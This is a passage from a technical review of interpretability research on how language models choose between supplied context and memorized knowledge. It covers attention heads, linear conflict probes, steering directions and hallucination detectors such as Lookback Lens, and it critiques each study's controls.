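| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

The drop after a single false sentence fits the later part of Goyal and colleagues' curve, but this comparison has only a start and an end point, so it can't show whether the rate first rose. The tuned models still accepted most false passages, so they had mainly become more resistant to short, unsupported claims. That resistance is also a drawback when a short statement in the prompt is a correct update.

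In other comparisons, the effect of tuning depends on the training recipe. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that base models generally follow contradictory context at least as often as their tuned versions, but the tuned Qwen3-8B agreed with the text 18.1% more often than its base model. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, the Instruct versions of Ministral-3 relied more on memory than their base models did, but the Reasoning versions gave the memory answer 5 points less often.

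The chat format may matter too. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that tuned models became worse at using supplied text when the prompt was in chat format, and links this to a learned bias between the user's and the assistant's turns. Pandere and colleagues used no chat format, so it can't explain the drop they found. *On the Loss of Context-awareness* also found that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on a text from the user. Marking those examples with a special token during training, and adding the token to later prompts, improved the use of supplied text.

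### What the labels can still mean

Instruction tuning changed the answers without replacing the heads involved. Pandere and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly a small change in their output would shift the model between the two answers. Eight to ten of the top ten heads were the same before and after tuning, for both kinds of conflict. The connections between components overlapped less, especially in Qwen. They also gave each head an index:

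S = (pull toward context − pull toward memory) / (sum of the two pulls' absolute sizes)

Purely context-favoring heads have an index of 1, and purely memory-favoring heads have an index of −1. A head with a pull of 0.6 toward context and 0.2 toward memory has an index of 0.5. After tuning, only two or three heads per model family switched from favoring one source to favoring the other, and the average index changed by less than 0.05.

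Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning reweights the same heads toward memory. But the index doesn't measure how strongly a head pulls, so a head with pulls of 0.06 and 0.02 also scores 0.5. In Qwen, the average even moved slightly toward the context. The stable index shows that most heads kept their roles, but it doesn't explain why the context-following rate fell by 41 to 50 points.

Ablation gives better evidence that the labels are useful. In the base models, replacing the outputs of five context heads with their average values lowered the context-following rate by 83 points in Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. In the tuned models, which started with lower rates, it fell by 34, 12 and 10 points. Ablating random sets of five heads from the same part of the network changed the rate by three points or less on average. Ablating five memory heads had a smaller effect than ablating context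 heads and raised the rate by 4 to 25 points.

The label "context head" is therefore meaningful, but it describes only a head's measured effect in one model, on one kind of prompt, with the other heads intact. The same head may also handle memorized facts. Before relying on a head for both short false statements and long persuasive passages, a researcher has to test it on both. JuICE follows this rule when it selects heads, leaving out any whose effect reverses between the kinds of prompt it tests.

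## Whether a model registers that context and memory conflict

Copying heads and recall layers can promote different answers without any part of the model registering the conflict. But if the activations contain a sign of the conflict, an application could read it and warn the user before the model answers. Several groups have looked for such a sign with linear probes.

### A probe for conflict

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, first record the model's memory answer to each question. They then use two prompts, one with a passage that supports this answer and one with a passage that contradicts it, such as an altered passage from NQ-Swap. The model runs on both prompts, and the researchers save its activation h at the last token, just before it produces the first word of its answer. At each layer, they fit a logistic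 regression:

P(conflict | h) = σ(w · h)

Here w is a learned weight vector, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. No question appears in both the training and test sets, so the probe can't succeed by memorizing questions.

In Llama-3-8B, the probe's accuracy on NQ-Swap is at chance in the early layers, starts rising around layer 8 and peaks at about 90% at layer 14 of 32. Its AUROC, the chance that a random conflict prompt gets a higher score than a random agreeing one (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect), rises from the first layer to the 14th and then declines slightly. In Llama-2-7B, the signal peaks at layer 13 or 14 on three different test sets. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, found a similar rise toward the middle layers in Gemma-2-9B and treated it as a clue to which layers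 their steering method, SpARE, should edit.

After layer 14, probes on the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers do much worse than probes on the residual stream, so the later layers probably add little new information about the conflict.

### Skewed activations before a context answer

Zhao and colleagues trained a second probe only on prompts whose passage contradicts the model's memory, to predict whether the model would answer from the passage or from memory. Its accuracy peaks at layer 16 or 17, slightly later than the conflict probe's. They infer that the model chooses a source after it detects the conflict. The later peak is weak evidence for that order, because a probe does best where information is easiest to read, which may not be where the model computes or uses it.

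The activations also differ in shape. When Llama-3-8B is about to give the context answer, its residual stream is more skewed from about layer 20 to layer 30, meaning that a few coordinates account for more of the vector. One of the three measures they used is the Hoyer index:

H = (√d − ‖h‖₁ / ‖h‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Here d is the number of coordinates, ‖h‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values, and ‖h‖₂ is the vector's length. The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have length 2, but the first has an index of 0 and the second has an index of 1. The vector (1.8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is about as long and has an index of about 0.35. In the experiment, neither ‖h‖₁ nor ‖h‖₂ differed significantly between the two groups, so the activations before a context answer aren't simply larger.

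Zhao and colleagues use the skewness to predict the answer but don't establish its cause. Copying heads might write one word very strongly into the residual stream, or the model might assign a higher probability to a word that has just appeared in its context. The difference could also come from the questions, since a model may follow the text mostly on facts it has memorized less well. Comparing two wordings of the same question, one that leads the model to answer from the text and one that leads it to answer from memory, would help separate these explanations.

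### What else the probe could be reading

Like any probe, a conflict probe may be reading something other than conflict. Three alternatives need their own controls:

| What the probe may be reading | A control |
|---|---|
| Wording that is typical of the altered passages | Train a classifier on the text alone, or test the probe on a different kind of task |
| Implausible content, such as a TV season with 775 episodes | Use true passages that contradict a model's mistaken memory |
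| The answer the model is about to give | Compare agreeing prompts with conflict prompts on which the model still gives the memory answer |

Using the same questions with both kinds of passage, as Zhao and colleagues do, rules out differences in topic but none of these three.

Implausibility is a particular problem for *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), which trains its probe on single statements from a fact-editing dataset. Each true statement has an altered counterpart, so the probe can succeed by telling true statements from false ones. For the model, this may be the same as comparing a statement with its memory, but in practice such a probe might miss a plausible error or flag surprising but true news. The paper also reports that irrelevant passages make the two groups less distinct. In four Qwen models, the groups were most distinct at the deepest layer measured rather than in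 the middle, so the signal's location depends on the setup.

### Deprecated code

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) extended the test to programming in *That's Deprecated!*. They had three Llama 3 models write Python programs, then told the models that a function or operator in their code no longer existed. They also asked the models about capitals and Olympic winners after giving them false statements. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on the 8-billion-parameter model.

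| Layer | Questions | Code | Trained on questions, tested on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.4% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 90.3% | 98.9% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 96.6% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 97.5% | 100.0% | 80.7% |
| 24 | 98.7% | 100.0% | 51.1% |
| 31 | 99.4% | 100.0% | 50.0% |

About two-thirds of the question prompts contained a conflict, so a probe that always guessed "conflict" would match the 66.4% accuracy at layer 0. The probe seems to separate prompts with conflicting statements from prompts with true ones, since those are the classes Bae and colleagues count, although they describe it as detecting which source the model relies on. On code, it may just recognize a sentence saying that something is deprecated.

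The model mostly did not act on these announcements. When told that a function no longer existed, the largest model still used it in 83% of its programs. A signal can therefore be easy to decode but have little effect on the output. The same is true of some signals about a source's authority.

The last column tests whether the probe depends on wording, because the code prompts share little wording with the questions. Accuracy stays near 50% in most layers but peaks at layer 20, which Bae and colleagues take as a sign that a more general representation of conflict emerges in larger models. But that is the highest accuracy among 32 layers. In the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy at one layer was 28%, which means the probe separated the groups fairly well but with the labels reversed. Since the code groups are so easy to separate, an unrelated direction might split them well by accident.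 Repeating the transfer test with probes trained on shuffled labels would show how often this happens.

Bae and colleagues also tested whether moving activations along the probe's weight vector changes the answer. They averaged the activations over conflict prompts (u) and ordinary prompts (v), and kept the part of the difference that lies along the weight vector θ, scaled to length one:

s = ((u − v) · θ) θ

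They added s to push answers toward memory and subtracted it to push them toward the context. Depending on the model and task, between 0% and 23% of the answers that could switch did so. For the largest model on capitals, the rate was 2%, even though its probe on the question sets was more than 99% accurate at the best layer. The direction that best separates the prompts is therefore a poor way to control the model's choice, at least at the one strength they tried.

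### Documents that contradict each other

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, used stronger controls to study a related kind of conflict, in which documents disagree with each other. They gave 16 models questions, each with five documents, and trained probes to distinguish three cases: one document answers the question ("answer"), none does ("refuse"), or two give different answers ("conflict"). The answers were invented names, so the models had nothing useful in memory. The results therefore don't directly show that a model compares a document with its own knowledge.

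The probes were 69% to 91% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing, and usually did best in the middle layers. Several controls make it unlikely that they relied on particular words:

| Control | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only word frequencies | 36% |
| Separate model trained to recognize contradictions | 37% |
| Probes trained on shuffled labels | 33% |
| Documents translated into another language and back (60 examples, two models) | 80% and 83% |

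The two models in the last row scored 88% and 89% on the full test set with the original documents.

However, the conflict prompts are also the only ones that contain two near copies of a document, which give different answers. Induction heads respond to repeated text, so the probe might be detecting the repetition rather than the conflict. A classifier based on word frequencies would probably miss the repetition, and translating both copies wouldn't remove it. Adding prompts with two near copies that give the same answer would test this explanation.

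The models often failed to report what the probes could detect. When prompted to refuse or report a conflict where appropriate, Qwen3.5-9B, which had no instruction training, was at most 34% accurate across four prompts, while its probe reached 91%. The gap was smaller for Qwen3-4B-Instruct (80% for the model and 89% for its probe) and absent for gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model tested (82% for both). Some models may therefore represent the state of the evidence without having learned to report it.

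Huq and colleagues also used activation patching at the layer where each probe worked best. Copying an activation from one kind of prompt into another often made the probes in later layers predict the source prompt's label. It substantially changed the wording of 63% to 83% of the replies. But patching replaces the whole activation, including any information about the answer, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the conflict signal.

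### Conflicts during long reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, a conflict can appear at any step. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 7,500 reasoning chains from three models that process images. Each input created one conflict, either between the picture and the text or between one of them and the model's memory. They used another language model to mark the spans of reasoning where the conflict appeared, and trained a probe to predict these marks at every token.

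Linear probes detected conflicts between text and memory with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.97 over all tokens. Taking the highest score within each marked span raised this to more than 0.98 in all three models, but a detector running during generation wouldn't have the span boundaries. The signal was strongest in layers 15 to 22 of the two 7-billion-parameter models and remained strong as deep as layer 39 in the 11-billion-parameter one.

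These scores are less impressive when conflicts are rare. In one of the paper's tests, the probe missed 46.6% of conflict tokens and wrongly flagged 11.3% of the others. Conflict tokens made up about 4% to 7% of the reasoning. If 50 of 1,000 tokens involved a conflict, a probe with these error rates would correctly flag about 27 of them and wrongly flag about 107 others.

The labels come from the text the model wrote, so the probe may detect that the model is writing a claim the annotator would mark, without detecting any comparison between sources. The probe distinguished text-memory conflicts from the other two kinds almost perfectly, but they may be easy to recognize because they are the only kind that doesn't involve a picture.

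Tang and colleagues then used the probe during generation to favor candidate tokens that it scored as free of conflict. In R1-Onevision-7B, this lowered the measured conflict rate from 0.10 to 0.02 when picture and text disagreed, but the rate stayed at about 0.15 when text and memory disagreed.

### Whether the context rotates the representation

A probe for conflict doesn't show what happens to the memorized answer when the model follows the context. In *Simulated Adoption*, Zhang and Lin (2026) compared the final-token activation before and after adding a prompt that presented a wrong answer as correct. They used questions from MMLU and a harder version of it, and kept only the cases where the model switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

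Before computing logits, these models rescale the activation x to a standard length. Leaving aside constants, the logit of a token y is

L(y) = (x / ‖x‖) · w_y

where w_y is the token's unembedding vector. Making x longer or shorter without changing its direction therefore has no effect. The context could still weaken the correct answer by adding a large vector in another direction, because rescaling the longer sum would shrink the part that supports the correct answer. Zhang and Lin call this dilution. The alternative is that x keeps its length and turns away from the correct answer. They measured the old length divided by the new one, and the cosine between the change in x and the correct token's vector.

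| Model | Old length / new length | Cosine with the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 1.01 | −0.115 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.978 | −0.060 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1.06 | −0.146 |

The activation got longer only in Llama, by about 2%. The measured cosines are close to zero, whereas a cosine of −1 would mean that the context directly subtracts the correct answer. Zhang and Lin therefore conclude that the context rotates the representation and bypasses the stored fact without erasing it.

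The measurements support a change in direction, but they don't show that the fact remains intact. Suppose the activation vector x has a length of 10 and points in the correct answer's direction. If it rotates 45 degrees toward a perpendicular direction and keeps its length, its component along the correct answer's direction falls to about 7.1, a 29% loss that measuring the total length wouldn't detect. To find out whether the activations still contain the fact, researchers would have to probe for the fact itself.

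Unrelated vectors also usually have a cosine near zero. Random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.016, so −0.060 suggests, if anything, a small push against the correct answer. Zhang and Lin report no comparison with random directions or harmless added text. They report that the cosine predicts the fall in the correct answer's logit well (R² of 0.90 in Qwen and 0.87 in GLM), but the formula for the logit makes a close relationship almost unavoidable when the length barely changes.

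Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, provide some of the missing controls. For each statement, they subtract the activation for a false response from the activation for a true one, with and without context, and compare the two "truth vectors". In Llama-3.1-8B's final layer, passages that contradicted memorized knowledge turned this vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did. Passages that agreed with memory turned it between 10 degrees less and about 2 degrees more than random text did. The contradicting passages raised the vector's average squared length by 20% in Llama and 26% in SmolLM3-3B, and lowered it by about 2% in the other two models.

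This is better evidence that contradicting text changes the direction of a representation, though the effect was weaker in the smaller models. In Qwen3-4B, contradicting passages turned the vector no further than random Wikipedia paragraphs did. Adarsh and colleagues also found no consistent relationship, across models and datasets, between either the angle or the length and changes in the probabilities of "True" and "False".

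## A direction in activation space that encodes which source to follow

When Bae and colleagues moved activations along their conflict probe's direction, few answers changed. Minder and colleagues looked for a direction that controls the choice between text and memory, and found one in each of the three model families they studied. Setting an activation's value along this direction to one number makes the model answer from the text, and setting it to another makes it answer from memory.

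### Prompts that differ only in the instruction

Each prompt in the controllable context sensitivity task contains a false text, an instruction and a question. The instruction is either "Only consider the context in answering the query" or "Ignore the context in answering the query", and the rest of the prompt stays the same. If the text says that the capital of France is London, the correct answer is London under the first instruction and Paris under the second.

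The score is pair accuracy:

(1/N) Σ [correct with "only consider"] × [correct with "ignore"]

Each bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over N combinations of text and question. A model that always copies from the text gets half of the individual prompts right, but its pair accuracy is zero.

Most of the texts are passages written by a language model that support false answers to 23 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or the maker of a product. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the attention layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples so that it would follow each instruction on most prompts. They needed this because patching can locate an instruction only if the instruction changes the answer.

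### The layers that carry the instruction

To find where the model represents the instruction, they took the attention outputs at the last token from a run with one instruction and copied, or "patched", them into a run with the other. Llama has 32 layers, which gives more than four billion possible sets of layers to patch, so they searched step by step. Starting from the bottom, they patched more and more layers until the answer from the copied run reached a probability of 88% at some layer. They then dropped the lowest layers for as long as the probability stayed that high. Sometimes a later layer suppressed the answer, and they added such layers to the patch until the answer led by 30 percentage points at the output. To read the answers at intermediate layers, they used a patchscope, a technique in which the model translates an activation into a word.

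Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. These layers seem to write only the instruction about which source to follow, not the answer itself, and later layers then act on that instruction. Even when the patch made the model give the context answer, that answer stayed unlikely until after layer 24.

The researchers then kept the instruction fixed and patched between prompts with different answers. Neither the context answer nor the memory answer carried over well unless the patch included layer 24. They hypothesize that this layer loads one answer or the other, depending on the instruction that earlier layers have written. The search finds one set of layers that is sufficient to carry over an answer, but other sets could also work.

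Feed-forward layers at the last token seem to matter less than attention layers. When Minder and colleagues patched the feed-forward outputs of every layer at that token, the probability of the copied memory answer reached at most 54%, compared with 86% when they patched the attention outputs of just seven layers. This fits the account of recall in which feed-forward layers make much of their contribution at the subject's tokens.

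### Setting one coordinate

The next step was to narrow the instruction down from whole layers to a single direction. A vector u of length one defines a line through activation space, and the matrix P = uuᵀ projects an activation h onto that line:

Ph = (u · h) u

The number u · h is the activation's coordinate along u. Minder and colleagues took the residual stream at the last token after layer 16, the last layer of the range that carries the instruction. In a target run t, they replaced only the component along u with the one from a source run s that had the other instruction:

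h̃ₜ = (I − P)hₜ + Phₛ

For example, suppose u = (1, 0), hₜ = (5, 2) and hₛ = (−4, 7). The patched activation is (−4, 2), with the first coordinate from hₛ and the second from hₜ. The researchers kept the model's weights fixed and trained u so that patching would make the source run's answer as likely as possible. If this works, the coordinate along u encodes the instruction, while the rest of the activation still encodes the text and the question.

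With u in hand, the second run is no longer necessary. The coordinate can simply take a constant value c:

h̃ = (I − P)h + cu

Minder and colleagues used a validation set to choose c = 6 for the context answer and c = −6 for the memory answer. They removed the instruction from the prompt and set only this coordinate, in one layer. This reproduced most of the instruction's effect. The fine-tuned model reached a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% with written instructions and no intervention.

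### Transfer to other models and questions

The same direction also worked in versions of Llama without this fine-tuning. In the original instruct model, it produced a pair accuracy of 73%, well above that model's accuracy with written instructions. Some of this control therefore existed before fine-tuning.

The base model scored 0% with no worked examples in the prompt, but with ten examples, steering raised its pair accuracy above that of the steered fine-tuned model. It probably scored zero because it could not do the task without examples, not because it lacked the direction. Steering was relatively ineffective in a base model fine-tuned on the task, perhaps because its weights had moved furthest from those of the model that supplied the direction.

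Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each needed its own direction. The settings were −100 for memory and 150 for context in Gemma, and 5 for memory and −5 for context in Mistral. The sign is arbitrary because u and −u define the same line, and the size depends on the scale of the model's activations.

Minder and colleagues also measured the coordinate without setting it. Across versions of Llama, pair accuracy had a correlation of 0.908 with the difference in the coordinate's value between the two written instructions. This difference was clear in models that followed the instructions well, which suggests that they use the direction in normal operation too. However, the correlation is based on only a few model versions, and better models may also separate the two instructions along many other directions.

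Both fine-tuning and steering worked less well when the model couldn't copy the context answer. In the arithmetic version of the task, a text may state that (5 + 1)/2 = 7, so the model only has to repeat the 7. If the text states that 5 + 1 = 8, the model has to divide 8 by 2 to get 4. The direction may therefore control copying from a text better than reasoning from it.

### What a single axis cannot distinguish

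In this task, the model must always choose between two competing answers. In ordinary use, the context and the model's memory may agree, or the answer may need something from each. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) argue in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* that these cases require two directions, one for reliance on the context and one for reliance on memory.

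Their argument is simple algebra. If the context contributes c and memory contributes p, each along its own direction, then a single axis can measure only a weighted sum, ac + bp, and many pairs of c and p give the same sum. The made-up values below use an axis that measures c − p.

| Situation | Context, c | Memory, p | Single axis, c − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources contribute strongly | 4 | 4 | 0 |
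| Neither contributes much | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Strong use of the text, some memory | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Moderate use of the text, no memory | 3 | 0 | 3 |

A reading of 0 on the axis could come from a well-supported answer or from a guess. Setting the axis to 3 is similarly ambiguous, because it doesn't determine how much the model uses its memory.

To learn two directions, Islam and colleagues added a third, neutral instruction: "Consider the context in answering the query." They trained the memory direction by replacing a neutral run's coordinate along it with the coordinate from an "ignore" run, with the goal of making the model give the memory answer. They trained the context direction in the same way, using "only consider" runs, and kept the two directions perpendicular. They learned both directions on OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense questions, and applied them to three other datasets. They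 used versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

One of their checks shows the benefit of separate readings for memory and context. With no text in the prompt, the memory reading p was 0.82 and the context reading c was 0.24. With the first 50 tokens of the text, p was 0.65 and c was 0.58, and with the full text they were 0.85 and 0.87. Both readings rose substantially between the partial and the full text, but a single axis would have shown almost none of that change, because the difference c − p moved only from −0.07 to 0.02.

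Other evidence for two dimensions is weaker. On a single axis, the readings for different kinds of question overlapped and averaged close to zero. This shows that the axis doesn't separate them, but not that two axes are enough. Islam and colleagues also report that two dimensions explain almost all the variance in the activations at the answer. That variance could have any cause, so the result doesn't show that the two dimensions represent context and memory.

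For longer explanations, they converted the readings into shares, c/(c + p) and p/(c + p). The shares add up to one, so this step again reduces the two readings to a single number. The first two rows of the table would both become 50% context and 50% memory.

They tested the separate controls on 450 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prompts with supplied texts. Another language model judged 243 of the original responses to contain invented content. Setting the memory coordinate to its average in faithful responses reduced that number to 202, doing the same with the context coordinate reduced it to 221, and setting both reduced it to 193. The memory coordinate had the larger effect here, which a single axis could not have shown. But the average memory share was similar in responses with and without invented content (54% and 51%), so reliance on memory is probably not the whole explanation.

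### Whether a trained direction reflects normal operation

Successfully steering a model along a direction doesn't show that the model uses that direction when nobody intervenes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how a trained direction can mislead. Suppose that changing the instruction raises an activation's first coordinate by 1 and doesn't change the second, while the rest of the network depends only on the second. Copying the whole activation from a run with one instruction into a run with the other then doesn't change the output.

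Copying only the component along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, adds 0.5 to both coordinates. The output changes because the second coordinate does. The diagonal combines the first coordinate, which varies but has no effect on the output, with the second, which affects the output but normally stays fixed. Training can find such a direction because it rewards any change that produces the right answer. Makelov and colleagues found examples inside feed-forward layers and argue that the problem is less common in the residual stream, where Minder and colleagues intervened.

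The problem also occurs in the residual stream, however. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared copying only the component along a trained direction with copying the entire activation, at 18,221 places in the residual streams of six small models. Like Minder and colleagues, they trained the directions with cross-entropy, which rewards a higher probability of the desired answer. At 16,489 of these places, copying only the component moved the output significantly more.

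One direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation because the effects of perpendicular parts roughly add up. If the whole activation has an effect of 1 and one direction has an effect of 3, the remaining directions must contribute about −2. The training objective selects the favorable part and leaves out the rest. But directions computed by subtracting one average activation from another had, overall, 0.88 times the effect of the whole activation on the tasks that allowed this comparison.

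Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test the choice between context and memory, so their results don't rule out the direction in Llama. An early experiment by Minder and colleagues offers some support for it. When they copied the entire residual stream at the last token, the instruction appeared to switch once they reached layer 16. The model therefore carries the instruction at the place where they later steered it. It is still unclear how much of the steering effect comes from the model's usual way of using that information.

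### Exchanging natural values

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) varied how authoritative a false claim sounded while keeping the claim itself the same. In a high-authority prompt, they wrote "The grass is definitely purple", and in a low-authority one, they described the same claim as an unverified rumor. The model then completed "The grass is", and the researchers compared its scores for 12 colors.

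The direction comes from prompts in which the claim was true, so the context and the model's memory supported the same answer. At each layer, it is the average activation for high-authority prompts minus the average for low-authority ones. This difference can't encode a choice between two answers, because these prompts support only one. The direction also wasn't trained to have a larger effect.

Adding this vector strongly affected how often the model followed false claims in the prompt. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times the vector at one layer raised the context-following rate on low-authority prompts from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the vector lowered the rate on high-authority prompts from 90% to 6%. But these changes to the activations are several times larger than the average difference that the wording itself produces.

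Shih and colleagues therefore exchanged the values that occur naturally. Let s be the direction, scaled to length one, and let z = s · h be an activation's coordinate along it. A low-authority prompt (L) receives the coordinate of the matching high-authority prompt (H):

h′_L = h_L + (z_H − z_L) s

They also made the opposite exchange and repeated each one in eight layers, recomputing the later activations after every edit. If p_H and p_L are the context-following rates before the exchange, the result is

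gap closure = [(p_L←H − p_L) + (p_H − p_H←L)] / (p_H − p_L)

where p_L←H is the rate for low-authority prompts that received high-authority values, and p_H←L is the reverse. Suppose the rates are 90% and 10%, and the exchange moves them to 66% and 40%. The gap closure is (30 + 24)/80, or about 68%. Because the formula adds the effects of two exchanges, a complete reversal would score 200%. A score of 68% means that the average exchange moved the rate about a third of the way.

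| Model | Gap closure | Average movement per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% | 15% |

Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues also used stricter controls, based on how the models' activations normally vary. In Qwen, the authority direction produced an average movement about seven times that of the strongest of these controls. The evidence is less clear for the other two models. The authority direction did only 1.2 times as well as one kind of control in Llama, and barely better than it in OLMo.

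This is good evidence that, at least in Qwen, natural differences along the direction contribute to the choice of source. These differences account for part of the effect of authority, and the test required edits in several layers because an exchange in a single layer had a smaller effect. The direction may not be the same as the one from Minder and colleagues, since it concerns how credible a claim sounds and theirs concerns an explicit instruction.

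### Directions borrowed from another task

The authority direction derived from the "definitely" and "rumor" prompts also worked when the prompts varied the credibility of the source, the evidence cited or the degree of consensus. But changing a first-person statement from "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered Qwen's answers by only about one percentage point, and the direction derived from that change had little effect.

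The direction carried over much less well to other questions. Shih and colleagues built a second task about what objects are made of and swapped coordinates in Qwen's activations along directions from each task.

| Questions tested | Direction from the same task | Direction from the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Colors | 73.6% | 21.4% |
| Materials | 57.4% | 8.5% |

In both rows, the exchanged values came from the task under test, so only the directions differed. The 73.6% and the 68% above come from separate analyses. The 8.5% was only slightly above the 4.3% for the strongest control. Methods such as ContextFocus steer with a vector prepared in advance, so this result is a reason to test the vector on the kind of question it will be used for.

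The values transferred between tasks better than the directions did. Inserting values from the color prompts along the materials direction closed 68.4% of the gap. This fell to 7.7% when the researchers broke the link between the values and the authority of the prompts they came from. The average color value for each authority level worked about as well as values from individual prompts. The transferred values seem to provide little more than a setting of high or low, which has to be applied along the right direction for the task.

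A third comparison used facts about states and facts about countries. A direction found with one set of facts separated high from low authority in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995 in every layer. But swapping values along that direction shifted the choice of source by at most 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states, while changing the wording shifted it by 0.454 for countries and 0.492 for states.

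These exchanges were made in one layer at a time and used borrowed directions, both of which also weakened the effect on colors and materials. The model may therefore still use authority when it answers questions about states and countries, either along directions specific to those facts or through changes spread over many layers.

### More dimensions and the controls they failed

Shih and colleagues tested whether adding more directions could capture the part of the effect that one direction misses, using 24 color subjects that they had not used to find the directions. The first direction again came from prompts with true claims, while the additional ones came from differences between high- and low-authority prompts with false claims. In Qwen, the average exchange moved the context-following rate 32.6% of the way with one direction, 69.1% with two and 83.6% with four.

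One control shuffled the authority labels and rebuilt the directions 99 times. With two directions, all 99 shuffled versions did at least as well as the original, and with four directions, 66 did. Another control kept the first direction and replaced the others with random mixtures of them. The original pair did not clearly beat these mixtures either. The added directions affect the answer, but their effect does not depend specifically on authority.

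A likely reason is that prompts with false claims also differ in which answer the model is about to give. Directions that capture this difference will change the answer whether or not the authority labels are correct. The same could happen in the two-dimensional analysis by Islam and colleagues, because its training directly rewards the context answer along one axis and the memory answer along the other. Repeating that analysis with shuffled instruction labels would test whether the two axes are specific to context and memory.

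## Detecting answers that depart from the context

A model given an accurate passage in its prompt may still write something the passage doesn't support. Researchers call this a hallucination, even if the added claim is true. Before the model starts its answer, conflict probes check whether the passage contradicts the model's memory. Other detectors track the model's attention and activations while it writes, so they can flag individual phrases.

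### Lookback Lens

The simplest of these detectors uses only attention weights. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, start from the idea that a model is more likely to invent details when it attends to its own earlier words instead of the prompt. For each head and each new token, they compute the average attention per prompt token, A(prompt), and the average attention per token already generated, A(new). The lookback ratio is

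A(prompt) / (A(prompt) + A(new))

Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the model has written 20, and a head puts 80% of its attention on the prompt and 20% on the answer so far. The average attention per token is 0.0008 for the prompt and 0.01 for the answer, so the ratio is 0.0008/0.0108, or about 0.07. If the head puts 98% of its attention on the prompt, the ratio is about 0.49. The ratio also depends on the length of the answer. With the original 80/20 split but 200 tokens written, it would be 0.44.

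Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 attention heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average these ratios over a stretch of generated text and fit a logistic regression that predicts whether the context supports that text. For training data, they had the model summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions, each with three documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o then marked the unsupported phrases and found none in 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers.

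The table shows the AUROC of three detectors. The first two were trained on one task and tested on the other. The hidden-state classifier reads the activations at layer 28. The entailment classifier is a separate small model, trained on about 731,000 examples to judge whether one text follows from another.

| Detector | Summaries, marked phrases | Questions, marked phrases | Summaries, 8-token windows | Questions, 8-token windows |
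|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Entailment classifier | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

The first two columns use GPT-4o's marks to decide where each stretch of text begins and ends. A detector running during generation doesn't have those marks, so the windows are the more realistic test, and on them even the lookback ratios are only moderately better than chance. The ratios outperform hidden states only on new tasks. When the training and test data came from the same task, hidden states did better on windows, scoring 0.973 on questions and 0.952 on summaries, compared with 0.871 and 0.853 for the ratios.

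For some heads, the classifier learned to treat a higher ratio, meaning more attention to the prompt, as a sign of hallucination. Chuang and colleagues suggest that these heads help keep the answer consistent with itself. On summaries, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.754 with only the 100 most positively weighted heads and 0.744 with only the 100 most negatively weighted ones. It reached 0.828 with the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign, so it performs better with both kinds.

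Llama-2-13B-Chat has 1,600 heads, more than the smaller model the detector was trained on. To use the detector on it, Chuang and colleagues ran both models on the same texts and fitted a linear map from the larger model's ratios to the smaller one's. On marked phrases, the transferred detector scored 0.735 for summaries and 0.782 for questions, compared with 0.840 and 0.843 for a detector trained on the larger model.

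The detector can also guide what the model writes. The model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, the classifier picks the one it rates as best supported, and the process repeats. With a classifier trained only on the first set of news summaries, this raised the share of correct summaries on a second set from 49.0% to 58.6%. On questions, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 74.2%. The entailment classifier worked about as well (59.0% and 74.2%), while hidden-state classifiers did not improve summaries. The method can't correct an error that appears in all eight candidates, and sampling them slows generation.

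### ReDeEP

Unlike Lookback Lens, *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) also measures how much the model draws on memorized knowledge. Sun, Zang and colleagues consider only cases where the retrieved passage is accurate and relevant, and propose that hallucinations arise when copying heads contribute too little and later feed-forward layers contribute too much.

Their external context score is computed for one head at one answer token. They take the 10% of passage tokens that get the most attention from the head and average their final-layer activations into a vector e. The score is the cosine between e and the answer token's own final-layer activation x:

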